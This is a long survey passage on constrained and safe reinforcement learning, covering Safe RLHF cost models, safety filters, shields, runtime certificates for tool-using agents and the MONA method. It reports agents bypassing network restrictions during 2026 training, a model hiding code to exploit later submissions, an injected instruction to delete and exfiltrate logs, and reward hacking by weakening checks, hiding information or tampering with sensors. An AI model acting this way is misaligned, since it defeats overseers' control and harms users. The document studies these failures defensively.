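Pandit and colleagues found that the Beaver cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. When someone asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, one answer said this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and recommended a locksmith. The cost model rated that answer as unsafe. It also rated a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical".

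Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking part of the loss for some of these errors. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison comes with two safety labels, so the comparisons do not outnumber the labels. The sensitivity to keywords is a stronger objection. Pandit and colleagues' own classifier does better, agreeing with human judgements about 92% of the time, but an optimiser can still exploit its remaining errors.

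HC-RLHF's safety test could support a guarantee about actual harm if people, instead of the cost model, judged the test answers. If they found no harmful answer among 300, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Overman and Bayati's bound also depends on reported harm. But the developer's confidence would apply only to prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note the same limit for HC-RLHF, because users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

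### Use by large developers

OpenAI had both methods that Safe RLHF uses years before the Peking group combined them. Dario Amodei, then at the company, co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons and the 2019 paper that used PPO-Lagrangian. InstructGPT still used a single reward model. According to Chittepu and colleagues' 2025 paper, developers usually either train one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness or combine two by rules of thumb.

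Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is the closest known case among large developers. Chittepu and colleagues mention it both as a heuristic combination of two reward models and as an example of using a safety model as a constraint. Dai and colleagues say its approach requires adjusting the weights manually, which the Lagrange multiplier automates.

Company researchers know the method. RePO has two co-authors at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and HC-RLHF has one at Sony AI. But the experiments use small open models. The smallest is the 70-million-parameter Pythia in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper that takes its objective and cost model from Safe RLHF. No large developer is publicly known to train its commercial models with a learned cost model and a Lagrange multiplier, but developers' silence about their training is only weak evidence that they don't.

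## Safe exploration in robotics, control and language-model training

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of the finished model. Safe exploration is harder because the limit has to hold from the first episode, before the agent knows what its actions will do. If $\pi_n$ is the agent's policy in episode $n$, $J_C$ its average total cost and $d$ the limit, the condition is

$$J_C(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every episode } n$$

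The Lagrangian method can't ensure safe exploration by itself, because it raises the penalty for harm only after harm has occurred. This is rarely a problem for chatbots, but engineers who let robots learn can't ignore it, and they mostly rely on safe sets, safety filters and shields.

### Expanding a set of safe behaviour

Yanan Sui and colleagues published a method for safe Bayesian optimisation in 2015, and Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause extended the idea to sequential decisions in 2017. The agent starts with behaviour that engineers know to be safe and extends it a little at a time. It determines how far it can go using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown quantity and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near past observations and large far from them.

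Suppose a cleaning robot has 50 cm of free floor in front of a vase and has to learn how fast it can drive there.

1. It drives at 0.5 metres per second, which engineers know to be safe, and records its stopping distance.
2. The Gaussian process predicts a stopping distance of 30 cm at 0.6 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and 42 cm at 0.8 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 4 cm.
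3. The robot adds a margin of $\beta$ standard deviations. With $\beta=4.5$, the upper limits are 39 cm and 60 cm, so only the lower speed is allowed.
4. It drives at 0.6 metres per second and updates the model. If the standard deviation for 0.8 metres per second falls to 1 cm, the upper limit there becomes 46.5 cm, and that speed joins the safe set.

The size of $\beta$ follows from the assumptions. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

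$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma+1+\ln(d_x/\delta)\big)}$$

where $B$ limits how far reality can be from the engineers' initial model, $\gamma$ measures how much the observations so far could have revealed, $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. With $B=1$, $\gamma=2$, one variable and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 4.5.

The safe set can grow only through safe behaviour. A robot that starts by passing a vase on the left may never learn to pass it on the right, because every policy in between hits the vase. The 2017 method also needed someone to reset the system at every time step, and it divided the state space into a grid, which is infeasible with many variables.

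Two recent papers from Krause's group at ETH Zürich avoid computing the set. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data. At each step the agent proposes an action $a_t$, and the system carries it out only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, and $Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the condition fails, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already used 6, and there is no discounting. The agent can take an action with an estimated cost of 3, but one with an estimated cost of 5 triggers the cautious policy.

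The agent also practises in a learned model of the environment, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still have collected, so it learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes it collect the data that reduces $Q$.

Vignola and colleagues draw $M$ random models of the environment and require the policy to stay within a slightly tighter budget in all of them. One of the models will probably be close to the truth if

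$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

where $e^{-\phi}$ is the probability that a randomly drawn function stays close to zero. With $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and $\phi=2$, two state variables require about 440 models and seven require about 120 million. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their simulations with Gaussian processes and five neural networks for a model car with seven state variables. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and found that far fewer models were enough. They also say that the theorems do not cover the neural-network version, which is the one that ran on the car.

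### Correcting an action before the robot carries it out

A safety filter leaves the agent free to propose anything and changes the proposal only if it is dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula $h(q)$ that is positive where the robot's position $q$ is safe, zero at the edge of danger and negative beyond it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, from Caltech, require the robot's velocity $v$ to satisfy

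$$\nabla h(q)\cdot v\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(q)$$

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin $h$ changes. The robot may approach the danger, but it has to slow down as the margin shrinks, and $\alpha$ determines how sharply. If the proposed velocity violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that satisfies it:

$$v^{\text{safe}}=v+\frac{b-a\cdot v}{\|a\|^2}\,a,\qquad a=\nabla h(q),\quad b=-\alpha\,h(q)$$

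The cleaning robot is at (0, 0) and the vase is at (1, 0), with distances in metres. The robot has a radius of 0.4 and the vase 0.2, so the margin is $h=1-0.6=0.4$. The margin grows fastest if the robot moves directly away from the vase, so $a=(-1,0)$. With $\alpha=1$ per second, $b=-0.4$.

The policy proposes a velocity of (1.0, 0.3), mostly towards the vase. This breaks the condition because $a\cdot v$ is −1.0, which is below −0.4. The filter adds $(-0.4+1.0)\times(-1,0)=(-0.6,0)$, so the robot moves at (0.4, 0.3). It approaches the vase more slowly but keeps its full sideways speed, which helps it get around. After a tenth of a second, the margin is about 0.36 metres and the limit on the approach speed has fallen accordingly. Without the filter, the robot would hit the vase in just over 0.4 seconds.

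The condition is exact only for continuous motion, but a computer issues commands at intervals. Yang and colleagues proved that with intervals of length $\Delta t$, the margin after $k$ steps is at least $(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k$ times the original margin, minus an error that disappears as the interval shrinks. They trained their robot with 5-millisecond intervals.

The example also assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. If it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second, but it has only 0.4 metres left. Engineers can include braking in the formula for $h$, or they can use a predictive safety filter, which Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed. This filter simulates the proposed action and searches for further actions that would bring the robot back to a safe state. If it finds such a plan, it allows the action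 and keeps the plan as a backup. The filter would have slowed the robot earlier, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

### Shields from written rules

Some dangers are easier to describe with a rule than with a distance. The cleaning robot, for example, might have a rule never to touch the electrical outlet until it has dried the mop. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh, Ufuk Topcu and colleagues published a method that turns such rules into a shield, a list of permitted actions for each state.

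1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until".
2. They build a finite model of everything the rule depends on, such as the robot's cell and whether the mop is wet.
3. A program finds the states from which the robot can always avoid breaking the rule, whatever the environment does.
4. In each of those states, it forbids every action that might lead out of them. The agent learns with the actions that remain.

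Suppose the outlet is in cell 5 of a corridor, and on a slippery floor each move carries the robot one or two cells. When the mop is wet, the shield forbids moving right from cell 3 or 4. Moving right from cell 2 is allowed, because the robot ends up in cell 3 or 4 and can still turn back.

The model in step 2 is often the difficult part. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate the shield from recorded transitions instead. They look for a set of states in which some policy can keep the system for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If the best action in every state has a 99% chance of keeping the system inside at each step, the set qualifies at $\epsilon=0.1$ for ten steps, where the probability of staying inside is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, but not for twenty, where it is about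 0.818.

They still need an initial safe set and must know which features determine the transitions. Their theorem covers a set chosen in advance, with independent data for each step of the calculation. The guarantee does not extend to the version that keeps updating its shield from the same data, so they call that version a practical template.

The tools differ mainly in what engineers must supply and in what they get for it.

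| Tool | What engineers must supply | Guarantee if the assumptions are right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set with a Gaussian process | A rough model with a limit on its error, the type of noise, and at least one safe policy | With high probability, the average cost is within budget in every episode |
| Barrier-function filter | A formula for the safe region and a model of how commands move the robot within it | A robot that starts in the region stays there |
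| Predictive filter | A model of the robot's motion, limits on its error, and a safe state to return to | The robot always has a way back to safety |
| Shield from a rule | The rule and a finite model of everything it depends on | The robot never breaks the rule, or does so with at most a given probability |

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an instantaneous constraint as a limit that must hold at every moment. Its examples include a drone's altitude and the torque of a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. The two ETH methods limit only the average cost, so they do not guarantee that such constraints hold.

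All of the tools require some prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues write that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the environment. The cleaning robot, for example, still needs either an engineer who already knows about vases or a cautious policy that avoids them.

### Counting violations during learning

The ETH groups tested their methods on a remote-controlled race car that takes 60 commands per second. It has to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them, and its sensors and motors respond with a delay. Wendl and colleagues started with a cautious policy from a simulator and let the car learn on the real track. In five runs, the car ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout learning.

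They also trained on simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the cautious policy had learned. Their method kept the highest cost recorded during training within the limit on every task. Where the other methods also stayed within the limit, it earned at least about as much reward as they did.

Vignola and colleagues gave the car 25,000 recorded transitions, or about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but slow policy. They then ran 75 episodes of learning and repeated the experiment three times. They limited the kinetic energy the car could lose in collisions, deliberately setting the limit at 15 to allow light contact with the tyres. The car improved on the original policy and stayed within the limit. A version that checked only the average prediction of its five networks, ignoring their disagreement, lost more energy in collisions during training.

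In these hardware experiments, "safe throughout learning" means that the cost stayed within a budget, so the car could still touch a tyre. The tyres were also soft enough to make mistakes tolerable. The experiments had three and five runs, too few to estimate how often a rare serious failure would occur. Vignola and colleagues did more runs in simulation, 25 per task. Their method stayed within the limit in every episode, while a standard algorithm without protection exceeded it on some tasks.

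*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives violation rates for a simpler simulated problem, in which a cart must balance a pole while staying within a stretch of track. When the cart had to follow a moving target, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, broke the position limit in 35.0% of steps. Adding a penalty to the reward reduced this to 18.3%, and adding a barrier filter reduced it to zero with no loss of reward. The safety margin never reached zero during training, and in the end the filter corrected only about 0.02% of actions. But the problem suits a barrier function unusually well because the limit applies directly to the cart's measured position.

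Yang and colleagues worked with a more demanding machine, the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, but it did all its exploring in 4,096 parallel simulations, where a fall damages nothing. The team then copied the finished policy to the hardware. Sensor noise and limited computing power make it hard to run a filter on a walking humanoid, so the team wanted a policy that would be safe without one. They used the filter only during training and added a reward term that penalised the policy whenever the filter intervened.

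To separate the effects of the two parts, they trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 new environments.

| Training | Success with the filter still on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

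When the filter was removed, an agent trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained without any protection. This is plausible because the filter prevents the consequences of dangerous actions the agent proposes, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing them. With both parts, the real robot avoided obstacles even when its operator steered it toward them, and it climbed 30 cm steps that made a robot trained without either part stumble.

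Robotics researchers usually avoid the problem of safe exploration by training in simulation. This works when the simulator is accurate enough, and the ETH experiments address cases where it isn't.

### Did the field retreat into robotics?

The experiments might suggest that safe exploration withdrew into robotics and control engineering when language models took over machine learning, and the researchers' departments fit this account. Yang and colleagues work in mechanical and civil engineering at Caltech, and most of Hashimoto's co-authors are engineers at Osaka. Angela Schoellig, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, published an article with two colleagues on safety filters during training in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2025. Much of the other work on filters that Yang and colleagues cite appeared at robotics conferences and in journals on control, transport or aerospace.

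The field had worked on robotics from the start, so its work there is not a retreat. The mathematics of the 2017 paper came from control theory, and Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause had already applied safe Bayesian optimisation to robots in 2016. Krause still leads much of the work. Both new ETH papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the problem they address, so the research is still connected to the AI safety literature.

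Machine-learning conferences also kept publishing this work. Wendl and colleagues presented their work at ICLR in 2026. Its predecessor ActSafe appeared at ICLR in 2025, and a related ETH method for moving policies safely from simulators to robots appeared at NeurIPS the same year. In 2024, ICML published a paper on learning in constrained MDPs without lasting violations. These examples come from the ETH groups' citations, which naturally favour their own circle. They show that the large conferences still accept the subject, but they don't measure its share of the programme, which may well have shrunk as the conferences grew.

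A wider group of authors works on the theory of constrained MDPs. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers at the French institute Inria, the University of Warwick and the Vietnamese company VinMotion. It proves a guarantee for the final policy, since that is the one a robot runs. In small problems, the number of episodes the method needs scales with $\epsilon^{-6}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error, down from $\epsilon^{-14}$. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000 times as many.

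The paper gives robots as its motivation, but its only experiment is a synthetic problem. Its guarantee also leaves out the earlier episodes, so the agent may break its constraints while it learns. Much constrained-MDP theory has the same limitations. This work continues the field's mathematics at machine-learning conferences but does not solve safe exploration.

One of Kushwaha's co-authors works at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, but the survey's examples of constraints that must hold at every moment come from robot arms, cars, drones and medicine, not language models.

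### A language model as an unknown controller

In October 2026 Ali Baheri of the Rochester Institute of Technology and Peng Wei of George Washington University, both in mechanical engineering departments, applied the control approach to language models. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) treat an agent that uses software tools as a controller that nobody can analyse internally and that its owner will replace within months. They therefore certify the shield around the model and leave the model out of the proof.

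They want to limit the probability that the agent ever takes a harmful, irreversible action during a task. The method has five steps.

1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent has permission to write" or "the agent has deleted something". The combination of answers is the state. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, hands control to a person.
2. The engineer lists the possible next states for each action in each state. Logs of earlier tasks supply estimates of how likely they are.
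3. The method surrounds each estimate with every distribution that the logs cannot rule out. If an action has too few observations, every outcome on its list remains possible.
4. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the highest probability of harm that any controller could cause:

$$\bar V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

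5. It forbids one action after another until this probability is within the chosen limit at the start of the task.

In step 4, $D(s)$ is the set of permitted actions, $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ the set of remaining distributions and $k$ the number of steps left. The size of $\mathcal C_{s,a}$ depends on the number of observations $n$. With two possible outcomes, $m$ uncertain combinations of state and action, and a confidence of $1-\delta$, the estimated probability of each outcome can be wrong by at most

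$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac2n\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}$$

For $m=96$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 3 percentage points with 4,000 observations and 20 with 100.

A shield can be built from logs that contain no accidents. In one test, Baheri and Wei built shields from 4,000 harmless episodes of a competent agent working in a small file system. A simpler shield that treated the estimates as exact assigned zero probability to harm, because the logs contained none, and certified zero risk. Under this shield, a simulated adversary caused harm in every trial. Their own shield blocked the unfamiliar actions, prevented all harm by the adversary, and forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action.

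They put the same shield around Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agent had to change a production file after getting confirmation. In 39 of 150 episodes, a hidden instruction in the first file told the agent to delete the logs and send them out. The table gives the results for the settings where the models' answers had no randomness.

| Controller | Harmful episodes, no shield | Harmful episodes, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
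|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The shield blocked premature permission changes and prompted the model again. The 3-billion-parameter model often responded by going back for the confirmation it had skipped, which made it more successful. No harm occurred in 1,050 episodes across all seven controllers, so the average harm rate is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

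The proof depends heavily on the facts chosen in step 1, which must include everything in the history that affects what happens next. Logs can reveal omissions but can't prove that the facts are sufficient. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, their statistical test detected the problem in four of the seven cases it could check. The guarantee also fails if a tool call can have a result missing from the list in step 2. Such lists are easier to write for a small file system that the researchers built themselves.

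The shield, like the checks on irreversible actions that others have built into agents' tools, is designed for finished agents. But the theorem covers any controller that respects the shield, including one that changes over time, so it would also apply to a model in training. Baheri and Wei did not test the shield during training, where it could have two problems. The limit applies to each task, so a 5% limit would still allow 500 harmful episodes in a run of 10,000. And Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained with a shield may behave badly once the shield is removed.

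### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, language-model agents took unauthorised actions against outside computer systems during tests and, later, during training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had reached outside systems during misconfigured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

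OpenAI went further in September, pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the pause came after an agent in training got around a network restriction. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents from the summer. The same month, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

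Neither company is known to have described these events as failures of safe exploration, and Baheri and Wei do not mention the pauses. The comparison is an interpretation, but the resemblance is close. Unlike a chatbot that only writes answers, an agent that can run code and reach a network may do damage while it is still learning, before limits on the finished model can prevent it.

Like the humanoid's trainers, developers had relied on a closed environment where mistakes don't matter. A simulated robot cannot leave its simulator, but a language-model agent's sandbox is software running on real computers, and the agent's task may reward it for finding weaknesses in software. The academic tools might help, but their assumptions fit this setting badly. A Gaussian process assumes that similar actions have similar effects, but changing one character in a command can make a harmless action destructive.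 A barrier function needs a formula for the safe region. Baheri and Wei's shield fits best, but it relies on the engineer's list of outcomes, which would omit an escape by a route nobody foresaw.

A pause resembles the most restrictive shield in Baheri and Wei's paper, which permits only HALT. They call this shield "safe and useless" because it always meets the safety limit but leaves the agent unable to do anything. The cautious policy in the ETH experiments also prevents harm, but the car keeps driving and collecting data. Language-model developers have no established equivalent of that policy, one they know to be safe in the training environment and could switch to in the middle of an episode.

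Safety cases would bring developers closer to the academic approach by requiring an argument for safety before learning begins. Vignola and colleagues have to state how wrong their model of the car can be and name a policy that is safe even with that much error. A safety case for a training run would similarly have to state what the agent can reach and what happens if a restriction fails. A runtime certificate could supply part of the evidence, covering the tool calls whose possible results engineers can list.

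## Where the researchers and their groups went

Some of the people who later wrote safety cases at AI companies started in the university groups that studied assistance games and side effects. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on assistance games, and Rohin Shah, who studied assistance for his doctorate at Berkeley, both lead safety work at Google DeepMind. Others stayed at universities or returned to them. Alexander Turner, who devised attainable utility preservation (AUP), resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026.

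### Six authors from five papers

The table follows six researchers from five papers in the older programmes: the first paper on cooperative IRL (2016), the one on constrained policy optimisation (2017), *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), the paper on invariance and partial identifiability (a preprint in 2022) and *AssistanceZero* (2025). The papers have 20 different authors in total, and the table includes at least one from each. The group is hand-picked, not a sample of the field, and it favours people who have a university web page or who left a company publicly. Moves before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, have their own column because they cannot have been a response to it.

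| Person | Paper | Position at the time | Move before November 2022 | Move since | Work after the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Cooperative IRL | Doctoral student, Berkeley | MIT, 2021 | None | Model internals, human feedback, oversight |
| Anca Dragan | Cooperative IRL, *AssistanceZero* | Professor, Berkeley | None | Google DeepMind, on leave from Berkeley | Heads AI safety and alignment |
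| Stuart Russell | Cooperative IRL, invariance, *AssistanceZero* | Professor, Berkeley | None | None | Assistance games, AI policy |
| Joshua Achiam | Constrained policy optimisation | Doctoral student, Berkeley | OpenAI, by 2019 | Not traced | Safety Gym (2019) |
| Alexander Turner | AUP | Doctoral student, Oregon State | None | Google DeepMind, after a Berkeley postdoc; resigned in 2026 | Steering language models |
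| Joar Skalse | Invariance | Doctoral student, Oxford | None | His own start-up, then King's College London | Reward learning theory |

Three of the six joined a large AI company. Achiam did so years before ChatGPT, and Turner has since left. Hadfield-Menell stayed in academia. When he appeared on Imbue's podcast in May 2021 (*Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, 2021), he had just finished his doctorate and was about to start as an assistant professor. His MIT page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, now lists him as an associate professor working on interpreting the internals of AI systems, learning robustly from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee those systems.

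Joar Skalse has largely kept the same research interests while changing employers. He left the University of Oxford on 5 May 2025, according to its *Joar Skalse* page. That February he had published *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, partly to attract other people to the questions. After Oxford he ran Deducto, a start-up he had co-founded. King's College London's *Joar Skalse* page now describes him as a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety and still lists reward learning and IRL among his interests.

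Turner changed research subjects before he joined Google DeepMind. As a postdoc at Russell's center in Berkeley, he helped develop steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. His page at MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, says he was working at Google DeepMind on "training invariants into model behavior" and mentions AUP only as past work.

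### Dragan and Shah at Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum describes his doctoral work as building AI systems that can learn to help a user without knowing at first what the user wants. He joined DeepMind before ChatGPT appeared. By December 2025, when he gave an interview to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he headed AGI Safety and Alignment there.

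Shah told Wiblin that his team mostly knows what to do, and that the hard part is getting it into Gemini, Google's language model. Google needs a single set of model weights to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make any of the others worse, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are much easier to change. Over the previous year or two, the team had therefore come to need people who would implement the obvious solution more than people who wanted to find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

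This helps to explain why the academic remedies for reward hacking and unsafe behaviour have had so little visible effect on commercial models. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures or a cost model with a Lagrange multiplier changes how a company trains the weights, which Shah calls the most constrained part of the system. A shield around an agent's tools doesn't change the weights, so on his account it should be easier to adopt. He advises outside researchers to explain exactly what a company should do and why it won't harm anything else the company cares about. Few of the theoretical papers do this, and most of the researchers who wrote them had no access to a commercial training run to show it on.

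Shah found the most useful outside research to be the work on what Redwood Research, a non-profit, calls AI control. In one version, a weaker model that the developers trust monitors a stronger one that they don't, and researchers measure how much harm the stronger model could still do if it tried. Shah expects arguments of this kind to be the main case for Gemini's safety inside the company in the medium term. Overman and Bayati similarly used small models to review a stronger model's patches, although their penalty came from AUP.

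By early 2024, Google DeepMind had made Dragan head of its new AI safety and alignment organisation, but she kept her ties with Berkeley and continued her university research. Underline's page *Anca Dragan* says that she is on leave from Berkeley for the job, and FAR AI's page *Anca Dragan* still listed both her Berkeley and Google DeepMind titles in July 2026. The bibliography *Anca D. Dragan* includes both university and company work for 2025: the Berkeley and Princeton paper on empowering programmers, a method for controlling recommender systems in ordinary language, a warning that people may not be able to monitor models' written reasoning for long, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. *AssistanceZero* also appeared that year.

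Anca Dragan's earlier reasons for working on safety did not depend on expecting powerful AI soon. In an undated statement on her Future of Life Institute page, written while she was a Berkeley professor, she said she was highly sceptical that anyone could extrapolate current progress to general AI "anytime soon". She worried that existing methods gave designers no way to avoid negative side effects, which could be catastrophic even with narrow tools. There is no public record of whether she had changed her mind about the pace of progress when she took the Google job.

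Several other people from the older programmes worked beside them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Victoria Krakovna, who worked on relative reachability, and Erik Jenner, a co-author of *STARC*, among Google DeepMind's safety staff. It also lists two papers on monitoring a model's written reasoning, both led by Scott Emmons, who had studied assistants that hide information. By its own account, the review spent only about two hours on each entry, but its list of 14 Google DeepMind outputs is a fair guide to how research topics changed. Most concern interpretability, monitoring or tests for dangerous behaviour. The closest to the older theory of reward hacking is a training method called MONA.

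### MONA: optimising one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner, Shah and others published *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* in January 2025. It addresses plans in which an early action looks harmless but lets a model collect an undeserved reward later. For example, in its intermediate submissions to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that could help it only in a later submission.

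Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with all the reward that follows. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and with an overseer's judgement of how promising it looks:

$$\text{Ordinary: }\ \max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: }\ \max\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_t+A(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent is short-sighted (myopic), while the overseer may look as far ahead as they can.

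Suppose a model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes them. The program passes careful tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training credits the first step with an average of 0.6 points for careful tests and 1 point for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the result of the second step does not count towards the first. If the overseer gives careful tests 0.8 points and trivial ones 0.1, the model learns to write careful tests.

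Adding the overseer's approval to ordinary training would be less reliable. If a pass is worth 3 points, careful tests earn 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 and trivial ones earn 0.1 + 3 = 3.1, so the model again prefers trivial tests. MONA works because it stops later rewards from influencing earlier actions. Overseers therefore have to judge a step before they see how it turned out, since a judgement that depends on the outcome would let the later reward influence that step again.

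Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three kinds of environment:

- In one, a language model completed a task in two steps and could weaken the check on its own work, as in the example of the tests. This stood for situations in which people delegate oversight to AI systems.
- In another two-step task, a language model could pass hidden information to its second step in coded form.
- The third was a set of gridworlds with longer episodes, in which the agent could tamper with the sensor observing it.

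In these tests, ordinary reinforcement learning led to multi-step reward hacking and MONA prevented it. Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA did so without being able to detect the hacking or using any information that ordinary training lacked. This is an advantage over methods that need labelled examples of the damage. But the tests had only two steps, apart from some longer tasks in simple grids, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents that write software for hours.

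The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can no longer discover long plans on its own. If an unusual set of tests would lead to a much better program, but the overseer doesn't see the point of it and gives it 0.5, MONA will still teach the model to write the conventional tests. A chess program trained this way would learn a sacrifice that brings an advantage 20 moves later only if the overseer could see that the sacrifice was good. This gives up much of what Skalse values in reward optimisation. A model trained with MONA might still outperform people by carrying out each step better or considering more options at each step.

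Approval also requires more feedback, since a task with a hundred steps needs a hundred judgements where ordinary training may need only one score at the end. Developers would probably train a reward model to supply most of them, and its errors would then cause the usual problems. An agent could still exploit any mistake that earns it approval within a single step, for example by writing tests that look careful to the overseer but check nothing.

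Shah thinks present training methods offer some protection even without MONA. He told Wiblin that developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most, so he would expect models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than form ambitious long-term goals. Unlike MONA's, this protection weakens as tasks get longer.

MONA keeps the older distinction between a proxy and what people want, but drops the older attempt to learn a person's goal. The overseer only has to recognise a good next step, so Arb Research groups MONA with debate and other ways of using AI systems to help align later ones.

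### What the university groups do now

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley still holds to its original aim. It describes its purpose as re-founding AI on "provably beneficial principles", because nobody knows how to turn being good for humanity into an optimisation problem. The call for posters for its tenth annual workshop, planned for about 250 people in June 2026, listed 15 suggested topics (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). These included "Human-AI collaboration and assistance games", interpretability, guardrails for language models, safety cases, formal verification and AI governance. Neither IRL nor side effects was listed, although "value alignment" could cover both.

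The Berkeley papers are better evidence of how much work researchers do on each topic than a list of suggested topics, which shows what the organisers wanted to hear about. Russell's group published learning algorithms for assistance games in 2026, so it still studies the game in its original form. The work on empowerment with Princeton replaced goal inference with a measure that a language model can compute. Cassidy Laidlaw's work shows the same mixture. ML Anthology's *Laidlaw, Cassidy* page lists *AssistanceZero*, the theory of correlated proxies and a paper with Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt on training language models with unreliable supervision, all published in 2025. According to the last paper's title, improving the training labels matters more than optimising for preferences when supervision is unreliable.

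At Oxford, Alessandro Abate and Skalse were still working on the theory of reward learning in 2025. ML Anthology lists 11 publications by Skalse from 2022 to 2025, nearly all about what a reward can express, how well it can be inferred from people's behaviour, and what happens when an agent optimises the wrong one. One from 2025 extends the work on partial identifiability to people who do not discount the future at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate found that such people's behaviour generally does not provide enough information to identify the best policy, whereas under the standard models of behaviour it does, at least for the same environment.

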